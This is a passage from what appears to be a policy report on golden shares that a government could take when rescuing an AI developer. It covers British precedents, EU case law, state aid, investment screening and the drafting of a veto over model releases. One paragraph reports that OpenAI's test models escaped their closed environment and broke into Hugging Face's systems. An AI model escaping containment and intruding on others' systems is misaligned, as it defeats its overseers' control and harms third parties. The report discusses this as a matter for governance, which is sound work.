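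The evidence from other companies is less clear, because the government had decided at the start which shares would expire. Jaguar and British Steel lost their protection on schedule or slightly early, while Rolls-Royce's had no end date. But even a share with no end date and a national security purpose could disappear. Ridley's 1989 list put British Telecom and Cable and Wireless in the same group as the defence companies, with shares of that kind. The government gave up its British Telecom share in 1997, and other companies have since bought both halves of Cable and Wireless.

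Some of the surviving rights were broad. Rolls-Royce needs government consent to sell a material part of any of its assets, including those with no military use. Rolls-Royce and BAE have also kept some takeover protection, but only against foreign buyers.

More of the cases fit another pattern, in which governments gave up a special share when they believed that another law already served the same purpose. In 2004 ministers justified redeeming the five energy shares partly by saying that existing law and regulation now gave enough protection. The government never took a special share in BP, which it regarded as a long-established private company (Hansard, 1988). When Kuwait's state investment office built up a large stake, ministers used merger law to make the office cut its holding to 9.9%. The armed forces, by contrast, could not easily replace Rolls-Royce as a supplier of submarine reactors,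 and a regulator could not create another supplier by issuing a licence.

On this record, a veto over selling the weights of a model that the armed forces depend on would have a fair chance of surviving the developer's recovery, and a better chance than a veto over ordinary commercial releases. If Congress later passed a licensing law for all powerful models, officials might decide they no longer needed a special power over one company.

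In most of these cases, ministers gave up the veto themselves by setting an end date, accepting a buyer or redeeming the share. In 2004 they acted partly because the European Court of Justice had ruled against Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA. A rescue agreement can bind the company and still depend on a later minister who dislikes special shares. Ridley told MPs that he did not "particularly like" them, because they might force him to make a choice that people could call partial.

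## Passing the European Union's tests for special shares

If a government in the European Union rescued an AI developer, its golden share would have to comply with the EU treaty's rules on the free movement of capital. The European Court of Justice has ruled against most of the special shares it has examined. The European Commission brought most of those cases, but once the developer had recovered, it could challenge the share itself in a national court, as could a shareholder or a blocked buyer. National courts must set aside rules that breach the treaty. These rules no longer bind Britain, which left the EU in 2020.

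### Why a veto counts as a restriction

Article 63 of the EU treaty prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between them and the rest of the world. Older judgments cite this rule by its earlier numbers, Article 73b and Article 56. Buying shares is a movement of capital, whether the buyer wants a say in the company or only a profit. A national measure restricts that movement if it is likely to deter investors in other member states from buying.

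France argued that its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine treated French and foreign investors alike. In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU treaty's ban on restricting capital movements covers more than unequal treatment. A German fund that needs a minister's permission to own more than 10% of Elf may decide not to buy, even if a French fund needs the same permission.

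The Dutch government held special shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG that gave it vetoes over mergers, share issues and other company decisions. It defended them on different grounds, arguing that they did not limit who could buy shares and that the vetoes had not discouraged anyone. In *Commission v Netherlands* (2006), the court held that such vetoes can deter investors anyway. If the state can block a decision that managers think is good for the business, the shares may be worth less, and a large shareholder has less influence than its stake would normally bring. The court did not ask for evidence that any investor had stayed away. By this reasoning, a veto over model releases would almost certainly count as a restriction, because a developer's investors are paying for the income from its models.

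Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, who advised the court but could not bind its judges, took a more generous view. He argued that the treaty lets member states organise the ownership of companies as long as they do not discriminate against other Europeans, so golden shares were not unlawful in themselves, according to the court's summary, *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001). The judges rejected the argument about ownership but accepted that a state may have good reasons to keep some influence over a privatised company that provides public or strategic services.

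A restriction is lawful if it protects public security or another important public interest and goes no further than necessary. The court interprets public security narrowly and requires a government to show "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society".

### The main judgments

| Judgment | The state's right | The state's main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
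| Portugal, 2002 | Limits on foreign ownership of privatised companies; approval of any holding above 10% | Economic policy | Unlawful |
| France (Elf-Aquitaine), 2002 | Approval of holdings above 10%, 20% and one third; right to oppose the transfer of four subsidiaries | Oil supplies in a crisis | Unlawful |
| Belgium (two gas and pipeline companies), 2002 | Right to oppose transfers of pipelines and other strategic assets, and to annul some board decisions | Energy supplies in a crisis | Lawful |
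| Spain (five companies), 2003 | Approval of mergers, break-ups, closures and some asset sales | Continuity of public services | Unlawful |
| United Kingdom (BAA), 2003 | 15% limit on any holding; consent to the sale of an airport or the closure of the company | Ordinary company law | Unlawful |
| Netherlands (KPN and TPG), 2006 | Consent to mergers, share issues, some investments and other decisions | Not a state measure; for TPG, the postal service | Unlawful |
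| Germany (Volkswagen), 2007 | 20% limit on votes; majority of more than 80% for major decisions; four board seats | A private compromise that parliament wrote into law | Unlawful |
| Germany (Volkswagen), 2013 | The 80% rule alone | Germany had already obeyed the 2007 ruling | Germany won |

Portugal's defeat at the European Court of Justice matters most for a government that wants its money back. Portugal argued that its rules for privatised banks, insurers, energy companies and transport companies helped it choose sound owners and strengthen its economy. The court replied that economic aims can't justify restricting the movement of capital. A government therefore could not defend a veto over an AI developer's asset sales by saying that a sale might reduce the value of the taxpayers' stake, and would have to show a danger to the public instead.

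According to *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2003), Spain's approval system applied to companies the state was withdrawing from, once it had cut its holding by at least 10% and owned less than half the company, or once it owned less than 15%. The court found no public interest that could justify the system at the tobacco company Tabacalera or the bank Argentaria. Oil, electricity and telephone services were important enough to justify some restriction, but investors could not tell from the law when the government would refuse approval. The court noted in its press release, *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), that the system's ten-year limit did not make it lawful. An end date would not make a badly drafted veto over an AI developer lawful either.

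### Why Britain could not rely on company law

Britain's defence of its special share in the airport operator BAA was somewhat persuasive. It pointed out that British companies may issue several classes of shares with different rights, and that non-voting shares are common. If investors could challenge this special share, they could challenge any class with stronger voting rights than their own. They could buy cheap shares that carried few rights and then use the treaty to demand more rights.

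In its BAA judgment, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), the court rejected the argument that special-share terms fall outside the treaty if a private founder could have put the same terms in a company's articles. BAA's terms did not come from the normal use of company law, because the Airports Act 1986 required a minister to approve the articles, and he had done so. The state had therefore used its public powers, and the treaty applied.

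Britain relied so heavily on this argument that it expressly declined to offer a public-interest justification, and the judges did not look for one. Britain could have argued that the country needed its main airports to stay open, although that would have been a weak defence of a 15% limit on every shareholder.

Germany made a similar argument and lost in the first Volkswagen case, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007). In the 1950s, the federal government, the state of Lower Saxony, the workers and the trade unions had claimed rights over the carmaker. They settled in 1959, and the workers and unions gave up their claims in return for protection against a dominant shareholder. Germany said that the Volkswagen Law of 1960 merely recorded this private bargain. The court held that a private contract becomes a state measure once parliament turns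 it into a law, partly because the original parties can no longer change it alone.

A government rescuing an AI developer could argue somewhat more convincingly than Britain or Germany that its golden share is not a state measure. Britain owned BAA and set the terms before selling it, whereas a developer's private shareholders would vote for the golden share themselves in return for money, much as they might accept conditions from a bank. But no bank would ask for a veto over model releases to protect the public, and the government would probably be using powers and money from a rescue law. An express law is the best protection for a golden share in the United States, but in the EU it would make the government's argument very hard to sustain. A European government should assume that the treaty applies and prepare its justification before the rescue.

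### What happens to a share that fails

A government that loses its case may keep its special share for years. The Commission first wrote to Britain about BAA in February 1999, and the court ruled in May 2003. Britain took the last steps to comply in July 2004, and the Commission closed the case that October, according to European Sources Online.

But a buyer who knows that the share is probably unlawful has less reason to give up. In June 2010, almost three quarters of the votes at Portugal Telecom's shareholder meeting supported selling the company's stake in the Brazilian mobile company Vivo to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion. The Portuguese government used its golden shares to block the sale. Eight days later, the European Court of Justice ruled that those shares breached the treaty. By the end of July, Portugal Telecom had agreed to sell for €7.5 billion and to buy into another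 Brazilian operator. The veto may have helped raise the price, but it delayed the agreement by only about four weeks.

Special rights to appoint directors can also fail these tests. The city of Milan cut its stake in the energy company AEM from 51% to about a third, but the company's articles let it appoint up to a quarter of the directors directly and vote for the others. Consumer and shareholder groups challenged this in an Italian court, which asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In *Federconsumatori and Others v Comune di Milano* (2007), the European court ruled against the national law that allowed such articles, because it could give a public body more influence over the board than its shareholding would normally bring.

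A state that mainly wants information can ask for non-voting board seats rather than stronger powers. France and Belgium each had two non-voting representatives on the boards of the companies concerned. The Commission did not challenge the French seats, and the court reviewed Belgium's and let them stand. A non-voting representative at an AI developer could tell the minister about a planned sale of model weights in time for the minister to oppose it.

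### What was left of the Volkswagen Law

The 2007 judgment concerned three special rights. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. Decisions that normally needed 75% of the votes at a German company needed more than 80% at Volkswagen, so a shareholder with 20% could block them. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they owned any shares.

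Germany later abolished the limit on votes and the board seats but kept the 80% rule. EUbusiness' *VW law guide* notes that the company's own articles contained equivalent provisions, which the German bill left alone. The Commission returned to court and lost in October 2013, as Agence Europe's *Commission loses Volkswagen Law case* (2013) reported. The judges said their 2007 ruling had condemned the 80% rule only when combined with the limit on votes, so Germany had "complied in full", according to Gardner Web's *Germany Prevails in “VW Law” Challenge*. Lower Saxony, which owns slightly more than 20% of Volkswagen, could therefore still block major decisions.

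A government could copy this by keeping 20% of a rescued developer and requiring more than 80% of the votes for certain asset sales. The 2013 ruling does not prove that such a rule is lawful, because the court decided only whether Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment. If the developer issued new shares, the state would have to buy enough of them to keep its 20%, or it would lose its power to block those sales.

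### Why Belgium's share survived

Belgium held golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. The shares gave the energy minister two powers, which *Commission v Belgium* (2002) describes in detail.

The companies had to notify the minister before they transferred certain strategic assets, used them as security for a loan or changed their use. He had 21 days to oppose the plan if he considered it harmful to the national interest in energy. The government's two representatives on each board could also ask him to annul a decision that conflicted with national energy policy. They had four working days to ask, and their request suspended the decision. If the minister did not annul it within another eight working days, it became final.

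The court gave several reasons for upholding these powers:

- The companies made their own decisions, and the minister had to act if he wanted to stop one.
- He had only a short time to do so.
- His powers covered strategic assets, such as pipelines, and management decisions about them.
- He could intervene only when a decision threatened the aims of energy policy.
- He had to give formal reasons, and a court could review them.

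The Commission suggested that Belgium could protect its gas supplies with long-term contracts, licences or detailed rules for the industry. The judges doubted that planning or licences would let the government react quickly enough in a crisis. They thought detailed rules might restrict the companies more than an occasional veto would.

France's share in Elf had some of the same features. One of its powers covered only the majority stakes in four subsidiaries, whose transfer the minister could oppose but did not have to approve in advance. That power still failed the test because the decree set no condition beyond a general reference to protecting the national interest. Belgium's wording, "the national interest in the energy sector", was only a little more precise. Belgium also benefited because its government told the court that the minister had to give reasons, and the Commission did not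 contradict this. A government drafting a new share should therefore write more exact criteria than Belgium did and put the duty to give reasons in the share's terms.

### A checklist for a new share

No single judgment sets out all these tests, but a share that passes them would be hard to attack.

| Test | Main judgments behind it | What an AI developer's share would need |
|---|---|---|
| Does the veto protect the public from a serious danger, and not just the state's finances? | Portugal, France | A named danger, such as the theft of weights that could help attackers disable a power grid |
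| Does it cover only decisions that could cause that danger? | Belgium, Netherlands | A list of models or assets |
| Can the company tell in advance when the minister may refuse? | France, Spain | Published criteria |
| Does the minister oppose decisions instead of approving them all in advance? | France, Belgium | Prior approval only where later opposition would be useless |
| Must he act quickly? | Belgium | A fixed deadline, after which the company may go ahead |
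| Must he give written reasons? | Belgium, Netherlands | A duty in the share's terms |
| Can a court check those reasons against the criteria? | Belgium, Spain | A right of appeal, with judges who may see secret evidence |
| Do the rules treat investors from all EU countries alike? | Portugal | No preference for domestic buyers |
| Would a milder measure or an existing EU law do the job? | Belgium, France, Netherlands | A record of the alternatives and why they would not work |

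The Dutch government's special share in TPG had a good purpose but failed most of these tests. The court accepted that the government could protect the universal postal service, which only TPG could then provide to the required standard. But the vetoes covered the whole company, and the government had published no precise criteria for using them and did not have to give reasons. The court ruled against the share even though the government had promised to use it only to protect the postal service or its own interests as a major shareholder.

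### Three clauses for a rescued developer

A clause barring any shareholder from owning more than 15% of the company would very probably fail the EU's tests. It closely resembles the limit in BAA's articles, and it would block a Danish pension fund as well as a company controlled by a hostile government. The state could argue that no single owner should control a dangerous technology, but it would then have to explain why it couldn't examine each large buyer and oppose only those who posed a threat.

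Limiting the rule to foreign shareholders, as Rolls-Royce's articles do, would make it harder to justify if "foreign" included other EU citizens. The treaty has an exception for essential security interests connected with making or trading arms. The exception might cover a developer that built models only for weapons, but probably not one that sold a general chatbot.

**The company must obtain approval before every model release.** This clause would also fail as written. It would cover a minor update to a translation tool as well as a model that could help design a pathogen, and the company could not predict when the minister would refuse.

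A narrower version has a reasonable chance of passing. The court allows prior approval when a milder system, such as notification afterwards, would not achieve the same aim. If the developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them within hours, so an objection the next day would come too late. That is a strong argument for requiring approval before the company publishes the weights of its most dangerous models. The argument is weaker when customers use a model on the developer's own servers, because the company can cut off access if the minister objects. To justify prior approval there, the government would have to show that serious harm could occur in the first few days.

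The company could also argue that EU law already deals with the danger. The court accepts national restrictions only where EU rules do not already protect the same interest, and the AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission made a similar argument against Belgium, citing an EU directive on gas, but the argument failed because countries still had time to put the directive into national law when the Commission sued. A veto intended to protect consumers from unsafe products would be vulnerable to this argument, but one limited to national security would be safer because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states.

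**The minister may oppose the transfer of named weights within 21 days.** This clause comes closest to Belgium's share, but it still needs criteria, reasons and an appeal. It also has a practical flaw. Belgium told the court that notifying the minister did not suspend a transfer, which was tolerable because a pipeline would still be in Belgium three weeks later. A developer could send the weights abroad on the first day. The clause therefore has to make the company wait:

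> The company shall notify the Minister before transferring any listed model weights outside the group, and shall not make the transfer until 21 days after the Minister has received full details. The Minister may oppose the transfer only within those 21 days, and only if it would seriously threaten public security under the published criteria. The Minister shall give written reasons for any objection, and the company may appeal. If the Minister does not oppose the transfer in time, the company may proceed.

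The Commission might argue that this waiting period amounts to prior approval. The government could reply that the company may proceed if the minister does nothing, and that the court accepted a suspension in Belgium's second procedure. That suspension lasted no more than eight working days after the request, compared with about 15 working days here. The longer wait is probably defensible because officials have to investigate both the model and the buyer, but no court has ruled on it.

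The list of weights could also go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace its best model in a few months, whereas Belgium's pipelines stayed much the same from year to year. The share could let the minister add a new model that meets a published technical threshold. If the minister could add any model, the clause would lose the precision that makes it likely to pass the EU's tests.

### State aid: when the government has to leave

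A European rescue also needs the Commission's approval, because EU law generally forbids governments to subsidise individual companies without it. The Commission's 2014 guidelines for failing non-financial companies let a government provide loans or guarantees for up to six months. The company must then repay the money, submit a plan to restore its business or wind itself up. A company in its first three years of operation normally can't receive this aid, which could exclude a young AI developer.

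If the company needs longer-term help, its owners, lenders or new investors must normally cover at least half the cost of restructuring. If the state puts in equity, it should receive a reasonable share of any later rise in the company's value. The company then cannot normally receive such aid again for ten years.

This timetable gives the government a second chance to bargain. Officials who don't ask for a veto when they make the first loan can ask for one within six months, when the company needs restructuring money. Once it has that money, the company can expect little more aid for a decade, so it has less reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

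The Commission sometimes sets a date for the state to reduce its holding. Germany took about 99% of the gas importer Uniper in 2022, after Russia cut off the company's supplies. The Commission approved the rescue on condition that Germany reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. A stake of 25% plus one share is just enough to block changes to the company's articles, so Germany could comply and keep that veto without a special share.

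Germany sold its stake in Lufthansa sooner. Its rescue fund bought 20% of the airline in 2020, under temporary pandemic rules that raised the cost of the aid if the state kept its shares too long. The fund sold its last shares in September 2022, and Lufthansa had repaid the rest of the public money by then.

A golden share does not have to end when the company repays the state, because it ties up no public capital. But the Commission cannot approve aid whose essential conditions break other treaty rules, so it would have to consider whether the golden share unlawfully restricts the movement of capital. The government should submit the share's terms along with the aid, so that it can fix any problems while the company still needs the money, although the Commission's approval would not prevent a later challenge in court.

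### What investment screening can replace

From 17 January 2028, every EU country will have to screen certain foreign investments under a regulation that the Council of the EU adopted in June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* reports that the list of sectors covers companies that research or develop "artificial intelligence systems meeting specified criteria". Loyens & Loeff's *A mandatory minimum scope* explains that a foreign investor in such a company will need approval before the deal closes. Until 2028, protection will depend largely on each country's own law.

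For takeovers by buyers from outside the EU, screening is better than a 15% limit in a company's articles. The government can examine each buyer and refuse only the dangerous ones. The power comes from a general law, so a recovered developer cannot negotiate it away, and it also applies to developers that never needed a rescue. A buyer cannot avoid screening simply by using a European subsidiary, because the regulation covers foreign investments made through companies in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

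National governments will still make the final decisions, and they need good reasons. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had stopped a Hungarian company with foreign owners from buying a gravel producer. Hungary said it was protecting local supplies of building materials, but the court applied the same test as in the golden-share cases and held that gravel supplies were not a fundamental interest of society. A government could more easily justify keeping a powerful AI model from a hostile state, but it would still have to explain the threat.

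Screening would not replace the other two clauses. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens foreign investment rules, targeting sensitive sectors, gaps* describes foreign direct investment as an overseas investor gaining lasting control or influence over a business. An American company that licenses a French developer's weights gains neither, because it receives only a copy of the files and the developer's shareholders stay the same. A model release involves no investor. Screening would not stop a purely European buyer either, even one with poor security.

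A European government could therefore rely on investment screening for foreign takeovers and drop the 15% limit, the clause a court is most likely to reject. The golden share would then only need to cover the transfer of listed weights and perhaps the publication of the most dangerous ones. These narrower powers would be easier to defend under the treaty and would give a recovered company less reason to challenge them.

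## Drafting a veto over model releases

A veto over model releases needs more definitions than a veto over steel plant closures, because a plant closes once, while an AI developer may release a new model every few weeks and keep changing it afterwards. The government has to decide which uses of a model count as a release, which models the veto covers, what the company must disclose, who makes the decision, when they may refuse a release and how long they have.

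### Which uses count as a release

A developer can use a model inside the company, give it to selected partners, sell access to it or publish its weights. These uses differ most in whether the developer can undo them.

| Use of the model | A recent case | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, 2026 | Yes, but it may already have done damage |
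| Selected partners | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, if it runs on servers the developer controls |
| Paying users or the public | Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes; Anthropic shut off access on the day of a government order |
| Published weights | A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, January 2025 | No |

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

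Internal use is the hardest case for a veto to cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. A veto over releases would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the models.

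The government could extend the veto to internal use, but officials would then have to approve ordinary research. It would do better to ask for information, such as a monthly list of the most capable models in use inside the company and immediate notice if a model escapes.

The golden share's terms should exempt sharing a model with outside partners from the veto, but only for testing. OpenAI wants developers to remain free to share models with outside testers before or during a government review, which is sensible because testers find dangers that officials need to know about. But a company could call its thousand largest customers "testing partners", so the terms should limit the number of organisations and bar the developer from taking payment from them.

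### Which models need review

The simplest trigger for a veto is the amount of computing used to train a model, which a company knows before it starts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls this measure "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and further training can make an existing model more dangerous without pushing it over the computing limit. The article recommends adding tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after the original training.

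The government could also define the veto using the company's own safety categories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets "critical" levels of ability in fields such as hacking. But a company that had recovered could then narrow the veto by rewriting its definitions. Not For Private Gain describes a second OpenAI framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, as narrower and weaker than the original.

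The share's terms should instead name the tests and let a government body publicly update the passing scores. A new version of a model would need another review only if it did materially better on one of those tests than the version officials had already examined.

### Grounds for refusal

A phrase like "unsafe" would let a minister refuse almost anything. A California law, SB 53, offers a more precise line, at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that the law requires companies only to report how they reduce such risks, and argues for a power to pause a release that crosses a threshold of this kind. A golden share could combine the threshold with a short list of causes:

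> The Secretary may oppose a release only if it would create a substantial risk of more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or the model's escape from human control.

The clause leaves open whether officials may count dangers that other models already pose. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. If officials may count only the danger a model adds, the veto weakens whenever a rival releases a similar model. Counting the whole danger would let them stop one company from selling what its competitors already sell. Counting only the added danger is fairer to the company and easier to defend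 in court, but the veto then protects the public mainly when the developer is ahead of its rivals.

The terms should also bar the secretary from refusing a release because of the political slant of a model's output or to protect the value of the state's shares.

### Deadlines, silence and information

A company will want to be free to release a model if the government doesn't respond by a set deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, includes such a rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes but never block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

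The Institute for Security and Technology observed that such a requirement constrains developers only as much as CAISI's capacity allows. A rescued company would benefit from the same limit under a golden share, since it could submit three large models for review in one month and expect officials to finish only one. The share's terms could address this by letting the secretary extend the review deadline once, for a stated reason.

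The terms can safely treat the government's silence as consent when a model stays on the company's servers. This is a poor rule for published weights, because a release allowed by one missed deadline could not be undone. To keep the company from waiting forever, the terms could let it ask a court, after 60 days of silence, to order a decision within two weeks.

The deadline should run only from a complete request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained this rule in October 2025, when he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's non-profit to give him 21 days' notice of certain changes and to pay his reasonable costs, including those of outside experts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. For a model release, a complete notice would include test results, a description of the safeguards,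 the planned customers, and access to the model with its safeguards switched off.

### Who is competent to decide

In the U.S. Steel deal, President Trump gave the power of consent to the under secretary of commerce for international trade. A trade official can judge whether a steel mill should close but cannot tell from a company's summary whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

CAISI is the obvious candidate to do the testing. According to OpenAI's plan, CAISI would first need a legal basis, money, freedom to hire specialists at competitive pay, and secure computers for classified work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the list seems reasonable. Without these in place, a government could not write CAISI into a golden share in the week of a rescue and expect the veto to work the next month.

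The agency that tests a model should not also decide whether to release it. CAISI could publish a finding about each danger on the list, and the secretary, who answers to Congress, could then make the decision. The secretary would have to explain in writing any decision to block a model that CAISI had found safe or approve one it had found dangerous. A company might still suspect a political motive, but a judge could compare the decision with the technical finding.

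### Three drafts for the example company

Suppose the state and the example company, which recovered three years after its rescue, had agreed to one of these clauses:

> **Approval of every release.** The company shall not release any model, or any new version of a model, without the Secretary's written consent.

> **A 30-day right to oppose.** The company shall give the Secretary 30 days' notice before releasing a listed model. The Secretary may oppose the release within that time on one of the listed grounds. If the Secretary does not do so, the company may proceed.

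> **A veto over publishing weights.** The company shall not publish the weights of a listed model without the Secretary's written consent.

OpenAI's announcements in 2025, the last full year, give a rough idea of the workload. The company launched at least 14 language models or model families, from o3-mini in January to GPT-5.2-Codex in December. Image, video and speech models and updates to existing products bring the total to more than 20. GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would probably have been important enough for a 30-day review, and a lower threshold might have caught four more. OpenAI also published weights twice, in August and October, after releasing none for a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

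| Clause | Decisions a year at OpenAI's 2025 pace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every release | More than 20 | Officials cannot examine them all properly |
| A 30-day right to oppose | About 4 to 8 | Some dangers appear only after release |
| A veto over publishing weights | 0 to 2 | It does not cover models on the company's servers |

If the clause required approval of every release, 20 reviews a year of 30 days each would leave officials with one or two models to review at any time. Most would be harmless, so officials would get used to approving them and might approve a dangerous one too. The company would also have a strong commercial reason to fight the clause. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a month's delay can use up most of the time in which a model is the company's best. A recovered developer with rivals in the same position would ask for the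 removal of this clause first.

The 30-day right to oppose burdens the company much less, because the company can give notice while still testing. It is also close to what American developers already do. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked them to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

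But this clause would not have covered the best-known case of the year. The US government acted against Fable 5 only after researchers had found a way around its safeguards, when the model was already on sale. To cover such cases, the clause would also have to say that the company may not "continue to offer" a model once the secretary has opposed it on new evidence. That would let the state shut down a working product. Investors would accept this power more readily if each suspension ended after 30 days unless a court extended it.

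A company could also avoid the 30-day clause by improving a model in many small steps, none of which crosses the threshold for a new review. The terms should therefore require comparing each version with the last one officials examined, not the last one the company released.

The veto over publishing weights would place almost no burden on the example company if it sold access to its models, because it would already want to keep its weights private. A recovered company would therefore be more willing to leave this clause in place than any other, but the clause would seldom change what the company did. It would matter if the company changed its strategy, or if it began to fail again and its managers decided to publish everything before the money ran out. At a developer like DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, the clause would cover nearly every important release and meet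 much more resistance. The clause would not prevent theft, and a transfer to a single buyer would need a separate clause.

A government could combine these clauses by asking to make the veto over published weights permanent and to limit the 30-day right to oppose to a fixed period, perhaps ten years. The company would then have less reason to contest the permanent veto, and officials would have that time to persuade Congress to pass a law covering all developers.

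### The rights OpenAI has already granted

Something close to a golden share over model releases already exists at OpenAI, held by a non-profit rather than a government. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on condition that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

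The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. It also needs that approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with a few exceptions, such as some shares issued in acquisitions.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the model, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

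The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that the committee's requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. A right to request information may therefore delay releases more often than formal refusals do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays prevented any harm.

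Not For Private Gain found several weaknesses in September 2026. The committee consisted of part-time board members with no known staff. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders could not tell which decisions the committee had the power to stop. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards at CAISI, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the Foundation now has two directors without a vote at the company.

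The committee's approval right also rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive a sale of shares to the public. The Foundation keeps control of the company only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board can choose to give up. British ministers could also give up their special shares, and they often did.

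### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. The company gave a special class of shares, Class T, to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority of three.

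The founders have more power than that design suggests. Anthropic filed for its public share sale in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through their own Class F share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

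Anthropic describes the trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and managers. This role gives the trustees influence over the people who decide on releases, but no veto over a particular model. If the trustees disliked a planned release, they could warn the directors they had elected and replace them later, when the model might already have millions of users.

### How a state share would rank beside these rights

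Unlike loans, vetoes have no order of seniority, so any one holder can stop a release. If the commerce secretary approved an OpenAI model but the Foundation's committee halted it, the company could not release it, even if the armed forces wanted it.

Two vetoes can still offer less protection than they appear to if each holder relies on the other. The committee might scrutinize a model less because CAISI had tested it, and CAISI might do the same because the committee had approved it. The state's terms should require its officials to reach their own finding.

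A board seat would be harder to obtain than a veto. If a government rescuing OpenAI asked for a share that elected a director, the company would need the Foundation's approval. The Foundation would also have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to end its sole right to appoint directors. By comparison, AIG's board had one evening to accept its rescue. The government could avoid the delay by asking instead for vetoes and a non-voting board observer, a position Kolter already holds.

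OpenAI's directors must disregard profit on safety questions, and this duty might help the state keep its veto. Once the company had recovered, its board might want to buy back the golden share so that it could release models faster. If the buyback counted as a safety question, the directors could not consider the extra profit. OpenAI has not said how broadly it interprets "safety", so the state should write into the share's terms that any proposal to remove the veto is a safety question.

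A state veto over model releases would be new at Anthropic. If written into the charter, it would bind the directors whether the founders or the trust had chosen them. Before the rescue, the government would still have to check which existing classes of shareholders must approve a change to the charter.

### China's special management shares

Chinese authorities have used small stakes to influence what technology companies publish. State-backed investors take "special management shares", often 1% of a subsidiary, which give them far more power than a stake that size normally would. Hult (2025), in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*, lists the microblogging service Weibo, the livestreaming platform Kuaishou, and units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies affected.

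Weibo's annual reports describe how a state-backed company bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary that holds important operating licences in 2020. The stake gave the company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and to veto some decisions about content and future fundraising. A similar investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and also appointed one of three directors. China's internet regulator, which oversees censorship, is among the bodies behind these investors.

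The Chinese government can already make platforms censor their users through licences, fines and direct orders, and companies without a state shareholder obey too, so the shares are not the main reason for the censorship. But the shares give officials a place inside the company, where they can object to content before the company publishes it, without leaving a public order for anyone to criticise.

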